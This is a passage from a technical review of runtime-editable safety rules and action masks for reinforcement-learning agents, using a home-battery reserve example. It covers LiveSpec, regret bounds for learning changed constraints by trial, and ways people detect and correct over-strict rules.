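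The operator adds, removes or switches off rules in a web browser. At every step, the program combines the active rules into one mask, which it applies to a learned policy. If the agent visits the same state three times, the program treats the policy as stuck and switches to A*, a standard search algorithm, for the rest of the run. A* searches for a route to the goal that uses only actions the same mask permits.

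Editing a rule and executing the next step took 0.55 milliseconds on average across 75 trials, and less than 0.93 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The experiments covered nine settings in three small domains, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table shows the number of steps to the goal.

| Domain | No added rules | Rules that force a detour | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 36 | 38 | not solved in 200 |
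| Blocks World | 3 | 4 | not solved in 18 |
| Sokoban | 8 | 15 | not solved in 32 |

The learned policy solved four of the six easier settings on its own. In the warehouse it got stuck after 8 to 10 steps, and A* finished the delivery. The paper calls the six solved settings feasible but does not show that the other three have no solution. This matters because an operator would withdraw a rule that makes the goal impossible but might give the search more time if a solution exists.

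An edit that takes effect quickly can also leave the agent unable to comply. Suppose the battery is on course to hold 6 kWh at 17:00, and at 16:30 the operator raises the evening reserve to 10 kWh. The new rule takes effect within a millisecond, but the battery can reach only 8 kWh by 18:00, so no action is allowed. Before accepting an edit, the system should check whether the agent can still comply from its current state.

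### Why the policy also receives the rules

LiveSpec enforces the rules through the mask and also gives them to the policy as a list of yes/no inputs. The mask describes only the current step. If a distant corridor is closed, the mask at the next junction is the same as on a normal day, although the best turn is different. A policy that sees only its position and the mask would walk to the closed corridor before it met any restriction.

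The battery has the same problem if the reserve applies on weekdays but not at weekends. At 14:00 with a full battery, the mask allows the same actions on both kinds of day. On Saturday the battery can sell everything over the afternoon and evening, while on Friday it needs to hold 6 kWh at 18:00. The policy can plan for this only if its input indicates which rule applies. LiveSpec trains the policy to distinguish between rules by activating a random set of them in each episode. The experiments used only six sets of rules per domain, so they don't show how well the policy handles unfamiliar combinations.

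Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth explain the reasoning behind this design in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*. Giving the rules to the policy makes it more competent under different rules but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, so a shield has to ensure compliance. They also separate hard constraints from preferences, such as using less energy when there is time to spare. Editing a constraint changes the allowed actions at the next step, whereas editing a preference changes the reward, and the policy may need further training before its behaviour fully reflects the change.

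The policy may also need further training when a new constraint removes many actions, because it then has to act in situations it has rarely encountered. A supervisor can close a corridor that is already in the list of inputs, but the list has a fixed length, so a new kind of rule may require a new input and a retrained policy.

### Learning a changed rule by trial

When the limits change and nobody writes down the new ones, the agent has to discover them by trying actions. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) calculates how much this trial and error hurts the agent's performance. In the paper's model, an action is valid if a weighted sum of its d features is positive. The agent knows the features but not the weights. Each attempt reveals the exact sum for that action, and an invalid attempt ends the episode.

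Each informative attempt gives one linear equation for the d unknown weights, so an agent that never repeats a known mistake makes at most d mistakes. If an episode has H steps with rewards of at most 1, a mistake costs at most H. Over T episodes, an agent that assumes the most favourable weights still possible therefore loses at most

H · min(T, d).

In the worst case, no algorithm can keep the loss below (H/4) · min(T, d − 1), which is of the same order.

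In less extreme cases, the agent can lose much less reward by choosing when to experiment. In one example, it can test an unknown action at the start of an episode, where failure forfeits the whole reward, or take a detour and test an equivalent action at the last step. The detour reduces the reward by only one or two points. The optimistic agent never takes it, because it plans as if every untested action at the start will work. An agent using a second algorithm, λ-planning, does take the detour, because the algorithm weighs the reward given up against the chance of reaching an informative action.

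The old rule is useful if the new one is similar. Reboul and colleagues let agents start from the old weights and consider only new weights within a certain distance of them. Across 1,000 random problems, this lowered the losses of both algorithms, and it helped most when the change was small.

The approach works for feasibility limits, such as how much a new power converter can deliver in an hour, but not for safety rules like the reserve, because breaking a safety rule produces no error message.

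### Finding the false rejects

To find out whether a rule is too strict, the operator can start by logging every proposal the validator refuses and the state at the time. Under the misread reserve rule, the operator might find that on 95 of 100 days the validator refused a proposal to sell at 08:00 with 6 kWh stored. So many refusals ten hours before the reserve is due suggest that the rule may be too strict.

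This log is most useful early in training. If refused proposals carry a penalty, the policy learns to stop making them, and new refusals stop appearing in the log even if the rule is still wrong. An ordinary mask produces no refusals. The program can instead record how likely each blocked action would have been without the mask, but this is weak evidence because training does not directly update the scores of blocked actions.

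The next step is to try the refused actions in a simulator, with a separate check of the stored energy at 18:00. Selling 4 kWh at 08:00 takes the battery from 6 to 2 kWh, and two hours of charging restore the 6 kWh long before the evening. If the simulator is accurate, one run that keeps the reserve is enough to show that the refusal was unnecessary. A run that misses the reserve does not prove that the refusal was necessary, because a later action may have caused the shortage. The program should therefore search for later actions that keep the reserve instead of relying on the current policy to find them.

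Simulation can also show where the correct limit lies. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to a driving scenario that makes the simulated outcome agree with the rule. In the battery example, moving the same sale to later hours would show that the rule needs to block it only from 16:00, which agrees with the minimum levels that the shield computed. A language model then uses such evidence to revise the rule, for example by changing a limit or adding or removing a condition. The program accepts the revision only if it removes mismatches with the recorded runs and creates no new ones.

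People can judge cases that a simulator cannot. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and collects users' judgments of whether recorded runs were safe. It then looks for properties that distinguish wrongly blocked runs from unsafe ones and edits the rules accordingly. For example, it might add an exception for temporary files to a rule against deleting files. On 291 runs of programming agents and simulated robots, the edits removed up to 94% of the false rejects.

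The program chooses edits mainly by their F1 score, which combines the share of blocked runs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the rule blocks. Suppose a rule blocks all 50 unsafe runs and 50 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.67. An edited rule that blocks 48 unsafe runs and 2 safe ones scores 0.96, although it lets two unsafe runs through. For a rule like the reserve rule, an engineer should reject any edit that lets through an unsafe run the old rule blocked.

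Reviewers can also read the rules directly. *AIR* (2026) found that some generated rules for household robots were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves, while others were so general that they raised false alarms. It recommends that people check and correct the generated rules. For the battery, a reviewer could compare the contract with one decision, such as the refusal to go below 6 kWh at 08:00, and would probably notice the mistake at once.

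After the rule is corrected, the policy still has to learn how to operate the battery below 6 kWh, which it has never done, before it can earn the missing 1.50 euros a day.
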